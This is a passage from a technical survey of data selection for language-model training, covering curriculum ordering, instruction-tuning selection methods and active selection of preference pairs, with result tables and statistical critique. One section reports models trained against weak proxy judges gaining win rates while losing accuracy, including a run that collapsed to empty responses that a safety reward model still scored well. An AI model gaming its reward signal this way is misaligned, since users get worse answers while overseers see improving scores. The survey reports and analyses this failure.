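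The improvement does not seem to be an artefact of the automated judge. GPT-4 both scored the clarity of the pairs and judged the benchmarks, but scoring the pairs with a different model gave almost the same result (8.45). Human raters also preferred the two-measure curriculum in 58.3% of comparisons and standard DPO in 27.0%. *mR3* (2025), which describes training models to grade responses, reports a similar result. Easy-first order did best of the six orders tested, although picking the best of six on one validation set favours lucky results.

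The DPO gain remains when compared with the random-order control, but its size is less certain. Li and colleagues describe another baseline as training on all pairs in random order, and it scored 7.98. Standard DPO would normally do the same, yet it scored 8.15. This 0.17-point gap is larger than the 0.13 points by which ordering on clarity alone beat standard DPO, and about half the full curriculum's 0.33-point lead.

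## Instruction tuning: selection from large pools

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a language model on pairs of instructions and responses, so that it answers requests instead of continuing the text. Public collections contain millions of such pairs, and researchers have proposed many rules for selecting the best few thousand. On large pools, rules that select for general quality rarely beat random selection. It can be beaten easily by choosing examples similar to a known target task, though the lead shrinks as the budget grows.

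### Three scores

*Instruction-following difficulty* (IFD) measures how much an instruction helps a model predict the response. For an instruction Q and a response A, it is

IFD(Q, A) = s(A | Q) / s(A).

Here s(A | Q) is the model's average loss per token of the response when the instruction comes first, and s(A) is the same average without the instruction. A lower ratio means the instruction helps the model predict the response more. Suppose s(A) is 2.0. If the instruction lowers the loss to 0.5, IFD is 0.25, and if it lowers the loss only to 1.8, IFD is 0.9. The method selects the pairs with the highest ratios, on the theory that the model has not yet learned to follow these instructions. But a response that doesn't fit its instruction also has a ratio near 1, so the method can select faulty pairs, much as difficulty scores for images can select mislabeled ones.

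LESS is a gradient influence score, so it needs a few examples of a target task. It works as follows:

1. The developer briefly fine-tunes the model on a random part of the pool and saves several checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint t, LESS computes the gradient gₜ(q) for every target example q, and the update uₜ(z) that the optimizer would make after training on each candidate z.
3. A random projection compresses each gradient and update to a few thousand numbers.
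4. The score adds up their similarity across checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate ηₜ:

score(q, z) = Σ ηₜ · cos(gₜ(q), uₜ(z)).

The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, proposed a simpler score called RDS+, which needs no gradients. It runs each example through the model and averages the hidden states hᵢ of its L tokens:

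embedding = Σ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L).

For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get larger weights because the model processes text from left to right, so their hidden states reflect more of the text. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a candidate and a target example.

LESS and RDS+ both score each candidate separately against each target example. Ivison and colleagues combine the scores by *round-robin* selection, which cycles through the target examples and picks the most similar remaining candidate for each.

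### Six methods on two very large pools

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* tested six selection methods that do not rely on a stronger model, using two data pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, most of them machine-generated. The other pool has more than 440,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT, taken from WildChat. Each method selected 10,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and the researchers repeated random selection five times.

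Like IFD and LESS, two of the other methods rank examples by quality. SelectIT has the model rate each example from 1 to 5 and gives more weight to confident ratings. Cross-entropy selects the examples with the highest total loss. The last two select for diversity. DiverseEvol repeats k-center selection as the model trains, and ZIP selects examples that compress poorly alongside those already selected, which means they add little repetition.

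The table gives the average of six test scores covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. The last row gives the score a single run would need to stand out from the random runs.

| Selection | Llama3, OpenHermes | Llama3, WildChat | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 43.2 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Random (mean of five) | 53.0 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
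| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Whole pool | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| Needed to stand out | 55.2 | 54.8 | 60.0 | 60.3 |

The threshold comes from a prediction interval, which estimates where one more random run would fall. For Llama3 on OpenHermes, the five random runs scored 51.64, 52.77, 53.69, 54.01 and 52.89. Their mean is 53.0 and their standard deviation is 0.92. If random runs follow a normal distribution, a new one has a 95% chance of scoring below

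53.0 + 2.13 × 0.92 × √(1 + 1/5) = 55.2.

The factor 2.13 comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.64 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 1/5 under the root allows for error in the mean.

No method reaches 55.2, and LESS, IFD and cross-entropy score below the worst random run. In the other three settings, only cross-entropy and ZIP pass the threshold, both with Qwen2 on WildChat. Each of the 24 comparisons has a 5% chance of a false positive, so we would expect about one by chance.

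ZIP's gain may still be real. In a second experiment with 50,000 examples, it again stood out with Qwen2 on WildChat, scoring 61.2 against a random average of 59.6. But ZIP selects the same examples for every model, and Llama3 scored slightly worse on those 50,000 than on random ones (53.2 vs. 53.9), so a developer could not have counted on the gain.

The researchers ran their own significance test and found no method significantly better than random selection, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. This doesn't prove the methods are equal to random selection, because the test appears to rank scores from different benchmarks together. Those scores range from about 30 to over 80, so a difference of one or two points barely changes the ranking. Even ZIP's 1.3-point lead with Qwen2 on WildChat gave a p-value of 0.31.

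The study also altered two of the methods. LESS is meant to select data for a specific task, but here its target was 1,000 random examples from the pool, which removes its main advantage. DiverseEvol normally adds one example at a time. On OpenHermes that would have taken more than a terabyte of memory, so the researchers had it choose all the examples for each round at once, which can put near-copies in the same batch. The results are therefore good evidence about general-purpose selection at this scale, but weak evidence about LESS used as intended.

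Selection methods also had limited room to improve on random selection. Training Llama3 on a random sample of less than 1% of OpenHermes gave about 70% of the improvement it got from the whole pool. Training on everything beat the random average by 4.2 points in that setting and by 1.2 to 2.5 points in the others. But this can't explain why several methods did much worse than random selection.

### Length biases and lost variety

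Part of the explanation is that some scores measure length. The instructions that IFD selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens. The researchers point out that short texts tend to have extreme losses. An average over five tokens varies much more than an average over 500, so a list of the highest averages will contain many short texts even if they are no harder to learn from. Cross-entropy instead favors long responses because it adds up the loss over all tokens, and it selected many simple instructions with very long answers.

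The scores also neglected variety. To test this, the researchers grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each cluster instead of from the whole pool:

| Score | Llama3, top scores | Llama3, by cluster | Qwen2, top scores | Qwen2, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 50.8 | 51.3 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 51.1 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
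| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 57.2 |

Clustering helped most with the score that had done worst without it. Selection by cross-entropy improved by 4.9 points with Llama3 and 3.2 with Qwen2. The Qwen2 gain came entirely from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 55% to 81%. The model had scored 72% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on the data selected without clustering had made it worse at mathematics.

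The researchers conclude that diversity matters more than quality. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because none of the clustered selections beat the random averages of 53.0 and 58.1. Clustering restored variety that the scores had removed, but a random sample already has that variety. Something similar happens when difficulty scores are used to prune image datasets at high rates.

The study's best result came from deliberately selecting long examples from each cluster, in proportion to the cluster's size. The researchers tried this after noticing that most methods did better on WildChat, where examples average 1,142 tokens, than on OpenHermes, where they average 354. With Llama3, the method scored 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat. Both scores were above the threshold, and the WildChat score was also higher than that from training on the whole WildChat pool.

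This is promising but not yet convincing. The researchers devised the rule after seeing the other results and tested it on the same benchmarks. With Qwen2, the rule made almost no difference on OpenHermes (58.2 vs. 58.1) and did slightly worse than random selection on WildChat (58.6 vs. 59.2). With 50,000 OpenHermes examples chosen by the rule, Llama3 scored 55.4, slightly below the best random run. Long answers may help some models and not others, as the researchers suggest, but showing this would require tests on new models and benchmarks.

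### Benchmarks that disagree

A method can also look good on one test and bad on another. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared four methods with random selection in more than 60 configurations, all with the older LLaMA-7B. The methods were IFD, GPT-3.5 ratings, choosing the longest responses, and DEITA, which combines a trained quality score with a check for similarity. They were used to select 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four datasets that were much smaller than the pools above.

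Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two responses is better. The other methods' rankings changed with the budget. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, IFD ranked best at a budget of 5,000 examples and worst at 10,000. Some of this may be noise. Any two selections of 10,000 from Dolly share at least half their examples, which limits how much the choice can matter.

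The ranking of methods also depended on the benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, random selection did worst on every dataset. When Diddee and Ippolito averaged MMLU with other multiple-choice tests, random selection became competitive. They also compared AlpacaEval with IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements, such as a word limit. Methods that did well on one did not reliably do well on the other, and at the largest budget the correlation between the two was close to negative. On a fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise the better of two responses, training on the full dataset beat every kind of selection.

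A researcher with this many benchmarks could easily find one on which a new method wins. The disagreement also raises the possibility that no single set of examples is best for all the abilities that "following instructions" covers.

Diddee and Ippolito tested a variant of random sampling called "strict random", which drew only from examples that none of the methods had selected. It did worse than everything else in most of their tests. The methods could therefore recognise some valuable examples, but an ordinary random sample already included enough of them to be competitive.

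### When selection costs more than training

Diddee and Ippolito estimated what each method would cost on rented hardware or through a paid service. Choosing the longest responses costs almost nothing, so the table leaves it out.

| Dataset | Examples | GPT-3.5 ratings | DEITA | IFD | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 | $3.70 | $9.98 | $32.07 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | $12.66 | $33.80 | $111.15 | $15.60 |
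| FLAN | 88,000 | $21.46 | $57.20 | $188.20 | $28.60 |
| Evol | 196,000 | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

IFD took more compute than training on the full dataset in all four cases, and DEITA did in three. Keeping 1,000 examples instead of 10,000 hardly changes these figures, because a method has to score the whole pool either way.

The figures for IFD probably reflect slow software more than the method itself. IFD needs two forward passes for each example, one with the instruction and one without. Training on an example takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and the full training run went over the data three times. Scoring should therefore take less than a quarter of the computation of full training, not six times as much. Software made a large difference for DEITA, which took 120 minutes to rate 1,000 examples with ordinary code and 2 minutes with a faster inference program.

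Some methods take a lot of computation no matter how they are implemented. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* reports that DiverseEvol needed five to seven days on eight large GPUs, and that ZIP needed about a week of CPU time to select 50,000 examples. The study dropped another method that would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

### Selecting for a known task

Ivison and colleagues offer the strongest reply to these negative results. They selected training data for seven known tasks from a pool of 5.8 million examples. For each task, they gave the selector 8 to 500 examples, used it to choose 10,000 similar ones from the pool, and trained a separate Llama 2 7B model on them.

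About 94% of the pool came from three sources, so they used two random baselines. One sampled uniformly from the whole pool, and the other, called "balanced", took equal numbers of examples from each source as far as possible. The table compares both with IFD and RDS+. The random scores are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Target task | Random | Balanced random | IFD | RDS+ |
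|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 46.9 | 45.3 | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 17.4 | 16.5 | 13.0 | 33.9 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 42.1 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 42.9 |
| Questions in many languages (TyDiQA) | 53.2 | 50.9 | 40.0 | 54.9 |
| Programming (Codex) | 26.8 | 28.2 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 83.6 | 78.0 | 46.6 | 88.5 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | 15.1 | 29.0 | 44.6 | 53.5 |
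| Average | 40.7 | 41.1 | 35.8 | 50.5 |

RDS+ won on every task and beat balanced random selection by 9.4 points on average. Against the better random baseline for each task, it still led by 7.6 points. Most of that lead came from mathematics and chat, where RDS+ roughly doubled the balanced random score. On knowledge and reasoning, it gained less than a point over the better baseline, which could be noise in a single run.

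Two methods that select by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, averaged 30.4 and 38.9. Like IFD, they did worse than random selection. All three also did worse when selecting 10,000 examples from this pool of 5.8 million than from a pool of 200,000, whereas RDS+ rose from 46.4 to 50.5 with the larger pool. Selection from the larger pool is more extreme, because 10,000 examples are the top 0.17% of it but the top 5% of the smaller one. This yields closer matches when the score is useful, but a flawed score will select more extreme examples of whatever it wrongly rewards.

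### Why a known target changes the result

As with web text, a representative sample is less useful when the target task makes up only a tiny part of the pool. The main source of programming examples makes up 0.34% of the pool's 5.8 million examples, so a random selection of 10,000 contains only about 34 examples from it, and a balanced selection about 900. RDS+ can take as many as look useful. It increased their share when programming was the target, and took more step-by-step reasoning examples when the target was mathematics.

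The target examples also define what counts as useful. IFD doesn't use target examples, and it did worse than random selection both on OpenHermes and in the tests by Ivison and colleagues. LESS also did worse than random selection on OpenHermes, where its target was a random sample of the pool. With real target tasks and a pool of 200,000, LESS averaged 44.2, compared with 42.2 for balanced random selection. The two studies differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if LESS depends on a real target.

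Some of the gain may come from learning the style of a test rather than the skill it is meant to measure. The reading test compares a model's answer with a short reference answer, and Ivison and colleagues noticed in early trials that correct but wordy answers scored badly. A selector given 500 target examples with short answers can find other examples with short answers. IFD mostly selected chatbot conversations, which may be why it did so poorly on the reading test and so well on chat.

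A fairer random baseline could use the same information. For example, a developer who wants a model for mathematics could sample at random from the sources that contain step-by-step reasoning. Ivison and colleagues did not test such a baseline. It would be worth trying, because in 3D medical imaging a random baseline that used what annotators already know accounted for most of the apparent gain.

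Selecting data for the wrong target can work worse than selecting at random. Ivison and colleagues also selected a single training set using difficult chat requests from Arena Hard instead of examples from the seven tasks. In a test with 326,000 examples from the same pool, this worked almost as well as using the tasks themselves (50.4 vs. 50.9), and balanced random selection scored 47.5. But with a newer pool and model, it averaged 67.3, while random selection averaged about 74.7. Its chat score of 84.5 was the best of any method, but its reading comprehension score fell to 66.3, compared with 87.4 for balanced random selection.

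How a developer combines several targets also matters. Averaging each candidate's similarity to all seven tasks scored 47.9, hardly better than balanced random selection, while choosing candidates for each task in turn scored 50.9. Similarities to mathematics problems were consistently higher than similarities to chat requests, so averaging favoured mathematics at the expense of chat.

### Smaller gains at larger budgets

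Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested how the advantage of targeted selection over random selection changes with the budget. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000 for five target tasks, and trained three models for each setting. LESS with round-robin selection was best on three tasks, and RDS+ was best on mathematics. Targeted methods often beat random selection at small budgets, but random selection caught up with many of them as the budget grew.

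The best method also depended on the pool. When Nayak and colleagues switched to Dolci Instruct, a newer, carefully curated collection, RDS+ and a small embedding model matched or beat LESS on reasoning, programming and mathematics, but LESS still led on multilingual questions. Random selection was again competitive at larger budgets.

They explain the shrinking gain with a mathematical bound. It says that, with high probability, the loss after training on B random examples exceeds the loss after training on the best-matched B examples by at most

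C · [c · D · B^(−1/d) + D · √(log(1/δ)/(2B)) + W(pool, target) + W(best subset, target)].

Here d is the embedding dimension, D is the pool's diameter, δ sets the probability that the bound fails, and C and c are constants. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one set of points would have to move to match another.

The first two terms fall as the budget grows, but the first barely does. LESS embeddings had 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples multiplies this term by 20^(−1/8192), or 0.9996. The second term falls by a factor of 4.5, and the distance between the pool and the target doesn't change. The formula gives only an upper limit, and its proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which language models don't have. It is therefore a weak explanation for the decline in the experiments, though it suggests that selection can help more when the pool differs from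 the target.

There is a simpler explanation. A selector takes the best matches first, so each additional example is a worse match than the one before. Once the budget equals the whole pool, every method selects the same examples. What matters is then the share of the pool selected, not the number of examples, and the results of Ivison and colleagues fit this well:

| Selected | Pool | Share | RDS+ | Balanced random | Lead |
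|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 per task | 5.8 million | 0.17% | 50.5 | 41.1 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 per task | 200,000 | 5% | 46.4 | 42.2 | 4.2 |
| 326,000 for all tasks | 5.8 million | 5.6% | 50.9 | 47.5 | 3.4 |
| 939,000 for all tasks | 4.8 million | 20% | 76.1 | 74.7 | 1.4 |

The last row uses a newer pool and a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, so its small lead may not be due only to the share of data selected.

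Nayak and colleagues also found that choosing data closer to the target doesn't always improve test scores. LESS gave the lowest loss on the target examples for every task, but not always the highest test score. In one experiment, they sorted the pool by distance from the target, divided it into ten bands and trained on 500 examples from each. Distance measured with LESS predicted the loss very well, while distance measured with hidden states or a small embedding model did not. Yet on four of the five tasks, the closest band by the small embedding model gave better test scores than the closest band by LESS.

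Instruction tuning sometimes lowers a model's score however the examples are selected. Qwen3 4B Base, for example, did worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, after tuning than before, whichever examples the researchers selected. Comparing a selection method only with a random baseline would not show this drop, because that comparison leaves out the untuned model.

### Comparisons at equal compute

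A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between scoring and training. Yin and Rush therefore replace the usual limit on the number of examples in the subset S with a limit on compute:

cost of training on S + cost of scoring the whole pool ≤ K,

where K is now the total compute available.

Training on one example takes about as much compute as 3 forward passes, scoring it by perplexity takes 1, and scoring it by gradient takes 3. With a pool of 100,000 examples and a budget of K = 150,000 forward passes, random selection leaves enough to train on 50,000 examples. Scoring the pool by perplexity with the same model uses 100,000 passes, leaving enough to train on about 17,000 examples. Scoring it by gradient would take 300,000, twice the budget. If a model one-tenth the size computes the gradients, scoring takes only the equivalent of 30,000 passes, leaving enough to train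 on 40,000 examples. Beating 50,000 random examples is much easier with 40,000 selected ones than with 17,000.

Yin and Rush fitted curves to their results and estimated that perplexity scoring makes the best use of compute only when the model being trained is about 5 times larger than the scoring model. For gradient scoring, they estimated a ratio of about 10. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) notes that no method consistently beats random selection across compute budgets, and proposes making the budget part of the selection rule.

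Ivison and colleagues object that Yin and Rush used a fairly small pool, one target task at a time and a single pass of training. But on their larger pools, RDS+ is a poor use of compute for small selections. By their formulas, scoring 5.8 million examples takes about 190 times as much compute as training on 10,000. Their timings support this, since training on 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics card and scoring the 4.8-million-example pool took 87 hours. The gain of 9.4 points is for equal amounts of training data and doesn't account for this extra compute.

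The comparison changes for larger selections because scoring takes the same amount of compute however many examples are selected. RDS+ became the better use of compute at about 326,000 examples, where it did about as well as training on the entire pool. By the same formulas, scoring and training together took about 39% as much compute as training on everything.

A developer can also compute the RDS+ embeddings for a pool once and reuse them for every later project, because they don't depend on the target task.

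Smaller models can do the scoring too. When Ivison and colleagues selected examples with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score across eight trained models was 61.9, compared with 63.0 when they used the best selector, which had 7 billion parameters. Nayak and colleagues computed LESS scores with models of 135 million parameters, about one-fiftieth the size of the model they trained. Two of these matched or beat random selection on all five tasks. But a third small model, with 160 million parameters, often did no better than random, and the researchers could not say what makes a small model a good selector.

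## Preference data: active selection against random pairs

To make preference data, a developer collects responses to a prompt from one or more language models and has a judge compare two of them. The judge may be a person or a *proxy judge*, which is a reward model (a network trained to score responses) or a language model that stands in for human raters. In one broad test, an active method of choosing which pairs to label did not consistently outperform random selection. Other studies report clear gains, but they used different responses and selected for different kinds of pairs.

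### How a labelled pair changes the model

Most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r. The probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The better response wins 95% of the time if the rewards differ by 3 but only 55% if they differ by 0.2, so a label for a near-tie is little better than a coin flip.

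In direct preference optimization (DPO), let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before training. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

Each of the two terms inside σ is the *implicit reward* of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely. The setting β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin, and the size of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(margin):

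| Margin | Loss | Weight of the update |
|---|---|---|
| +2 (model agrees with the label) | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 (model disagrees with the label) | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Training on a pair that the model already orders correctly changes the model very little, unless the label is wrong, in which case it changes the model a lot in the wrong direction.

A selector can choose which prompts to use, which models write the responses, and which two responses the judge compares. It makes these choices before labelling, whereas a curriculum only orders pairs that already have labels.

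### Online DPO with a two-stage selector

Oh and colleagues tested the choice of prompts and pairs in *online* DPO, where the model in training writes the responses itself. At each step, the model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, a selector picks pairs, a proxy judge labels them, and the model trains on the result. The random baseline picks pairs uniformly. The active selector works in two stages:

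1. It keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from M responses as −(1/M) Σ log π(yₘ|x).
2. Among the responses to those prompts, it keeps the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

Both stages have weaknesses. The first stage favours prompts with long answers, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a negative log-probability of 69, while a 20-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.2 has only 32, although its tokens are harder to predict. The second stage cannot rank anything at the first step, because the model and its frozen copy are still identical and every implicit reward is zero.

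The researchers used 10,000 examples from each of three sources: harmlessness data and helpfulness data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, and general instructions from UltraFeedback. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B with several judges. DeBERTa is a small and fairly weak reward model, Skywork is a stronger one, and Beaver scores safety. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback with three sizes of GPT-5 as the judge. They ran each setting three times, with 625 training steps per run.

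The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's response to that of the model before DPO. The judge that labelled the training pairs also measured the win rate. As a separate check, the researchers measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and common sense. These are some of the results:

| Data | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
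|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.33 | −2.07 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.44 | −9.50 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |

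Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 settings, and active selection in the other 10. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but random selection won all six settings with GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback, active selection finished between 49.0% and 51.6% with these judges, so training on its selections had hardly improved the model.

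Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of generating responses, selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time matters most when a program labels the pairs, because paying people to label a batch of 64 would cost much more than three minutes on one graphics card.

### Win rates that rise while ability falls

A model's win rate under a proxy judge can rise even as the model gets worse. With the DeBERTa judge and harmlessness data, random selection raised Qwen3-1.7B's win rate to 98%, but its accuracy fell by 5.3 points. The fall was similar in all three runs. With the same judge, Llama-3.2-3B sometimes stopped answering the question. For example, it responded to a question about what the chemical naphthalene does with a remark about an election.

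One Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge ended in silence. Oh and colleagues checked 16 responses at several points in training:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 |

By the end, the judge preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time. An empty response to a harmful request is harmless, which may be why a reward model for safety gave it a good score.

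This combination of model and judge also produced the best-known exception to the negative result. On harmlessness data, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 points of accuracy with random selection and none with active selection. But the standard deviation across the three random runs was 15.9 points. Two runs that each lost about 0.4 points and one that lost about 28 would give this mean and spread, so the whole difference probably comes from one collapsed run.

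The other large losses look the same. By this count, about 6 of 81 random runs and about 3 of 81 active runs collapsed. Active selection may make collapse less likely, as the paper suggests for fragile models, but a difference of three runs could easily be chance. The reverse also occurred on UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa judge, where Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 points with active selection and gained 1.11 with random selection.

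The study covers only one active selector, and its largest model has 7 billion parameters. It provides good evidence against this selector in online DPO, but little about other selectors or much larger models.

### A case where random prompts fail

Random selection can also fail badly in theory. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a problem with N prompts, of which N − 1 are ordinary and one is odd. Every prompt has a better and a worse response. The difference in reward between them is the product z · θ, where z describes how the two responses differ and θ is what the learner must estimate. The values are

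- z = (1, 0) for every ordinary prompt
- z = (−1/2, √3/2) for the odd prompt
- θ = α · (1/2, √3/2) in truth.

The true difference is α/2 for every prompt. A learner with T labels, where T is much smaller than N, will probably see only ordinary prompts, which carry no information about the second coordinate. If all its labels favour the better response, the best estimate of the same length is θ̂ = (α, 0). This estimate ranks the responses correctly for every ordinary prompt, but for the odd prompt it gives a difference of −α/2, so the learner picks the worse response and loses α/2.

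The proof sets α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes wrong labels rare. The learner then fails with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. With N = 10,000 prompts and T = 100 labels, the failure probability is at least 98%, and the loss is log(9,999), or about 9.2.

Das and colleagues' active method labels the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Each label for an ordinary prompt reduces uncertainty about the first coordinate only, so the odd prompt's pair soon becomes the most uncertain, and one correct label for it fixes the mistake. They prove that the method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving the loss takes four times as many labels.

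The result depends on measuring loss at the single worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the random learner's loss is less than 0.001. Random sampling missed the one unusual prompt, as it usually will. That could matter a lot if the prompt is a dangerous request, but it would not show up in an average win rate. The active method also needs features that distinguish that prompt from the rest.

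### Selecting pairs whose order is in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to this worst-prompt measure and aim to order every pair correctly instead. They argue that a selector should not simply look for the most uncertain reward difference. If the estimate is far from zero, the order of the pair is already clear even when the exact difference is not. They therefore score a pair by its *remaining uncertainty*, which is the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference. Three invented pairs show how this changes the choice:

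| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Das and colleagues' method would select A, which has the widest margin of error. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would select C, which is closest to a tie, and Zhao and Jun's method would select B.

They prove that this can save many labels. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, and all but one have a clear winner. The two options in the remaining pair differ by a small amount ε. The method of Das and colleagues spreads its labels almost evenly, much as random selection would, and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the method of Das and colleagues needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200.

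Zhao and Jun tested the rule on real data, using human preferences from HH-RLHF. They kept a small language model, Gemma 2, frozen and trained only a linear scoring layer on its embeddings, adding 50 labelled pairs at a time. They repeated the experiment with 50 random splits of the data into training and test pairs. The model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when trained on pairs chosen by their rule than on pairs chosen at random or by four active methods.

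In a second test, Qwen2.5-7B generated eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each trained scoring layer picked the response it scored highest. Two reward models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, then scored the picks. Both gave higher average scores to the new rule's picks than to those of all five alternatives at three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

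A lucky split is unlikely to explain the result, since the experiment used fifty, but all of them reuse one dataset and one set of embeddings. Freezing the model also makes the problem easier for active learning, because only the scoring layer has to be learned. The tests only cover choosing among ready-made responses, and Zhao and Jun do not establish how much a better reward model improves a language model trained with it.

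Active selection can do worse than random selection even in this simple setting. In a simulation with 60 easy and 40 hard pairs, uncertainty sampling used its labels on the hard pairs, which all differed in the same direction. The model learned little about other directions and did much worse than it did with random selection.

### Selecting pairs with a large gap in quality

The largest reported gains come from the opposite kind of pair, one good response and one bad one. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to about 60,000 prompts from 30 language models in 12 families. For each prompt, a selector picked two of the 30 responses, and a large language model scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. An ensemble of small networks learned from these scores and predicted the quality of later responses, with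 a margin of error for each.

The researchers proposed two selectors. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one response's predicted range to the bottom of another's. DRTS draws random values from the predicted ranges and pairs the highest-valued response in one draw with the lowest-valued response in another. Three older active methods came from research on dueling bandits, which studies how to learn from comparisons. InfoMax picks the most uncertain comparison, while DTS and MaxMinLCB look for the best responses.

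The team used each set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement, in points, over the starting model. The DPO column averages tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The team treats differences of at least 0.8 points in the DPO column and 2 points in the last column as significant.

| Selection | Responses judged per prompt | DPO, average of four tests | Reward model |
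|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs. The three older active methods did worse than random selection. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses, but comparing two good responses gives DPO a weak signal.

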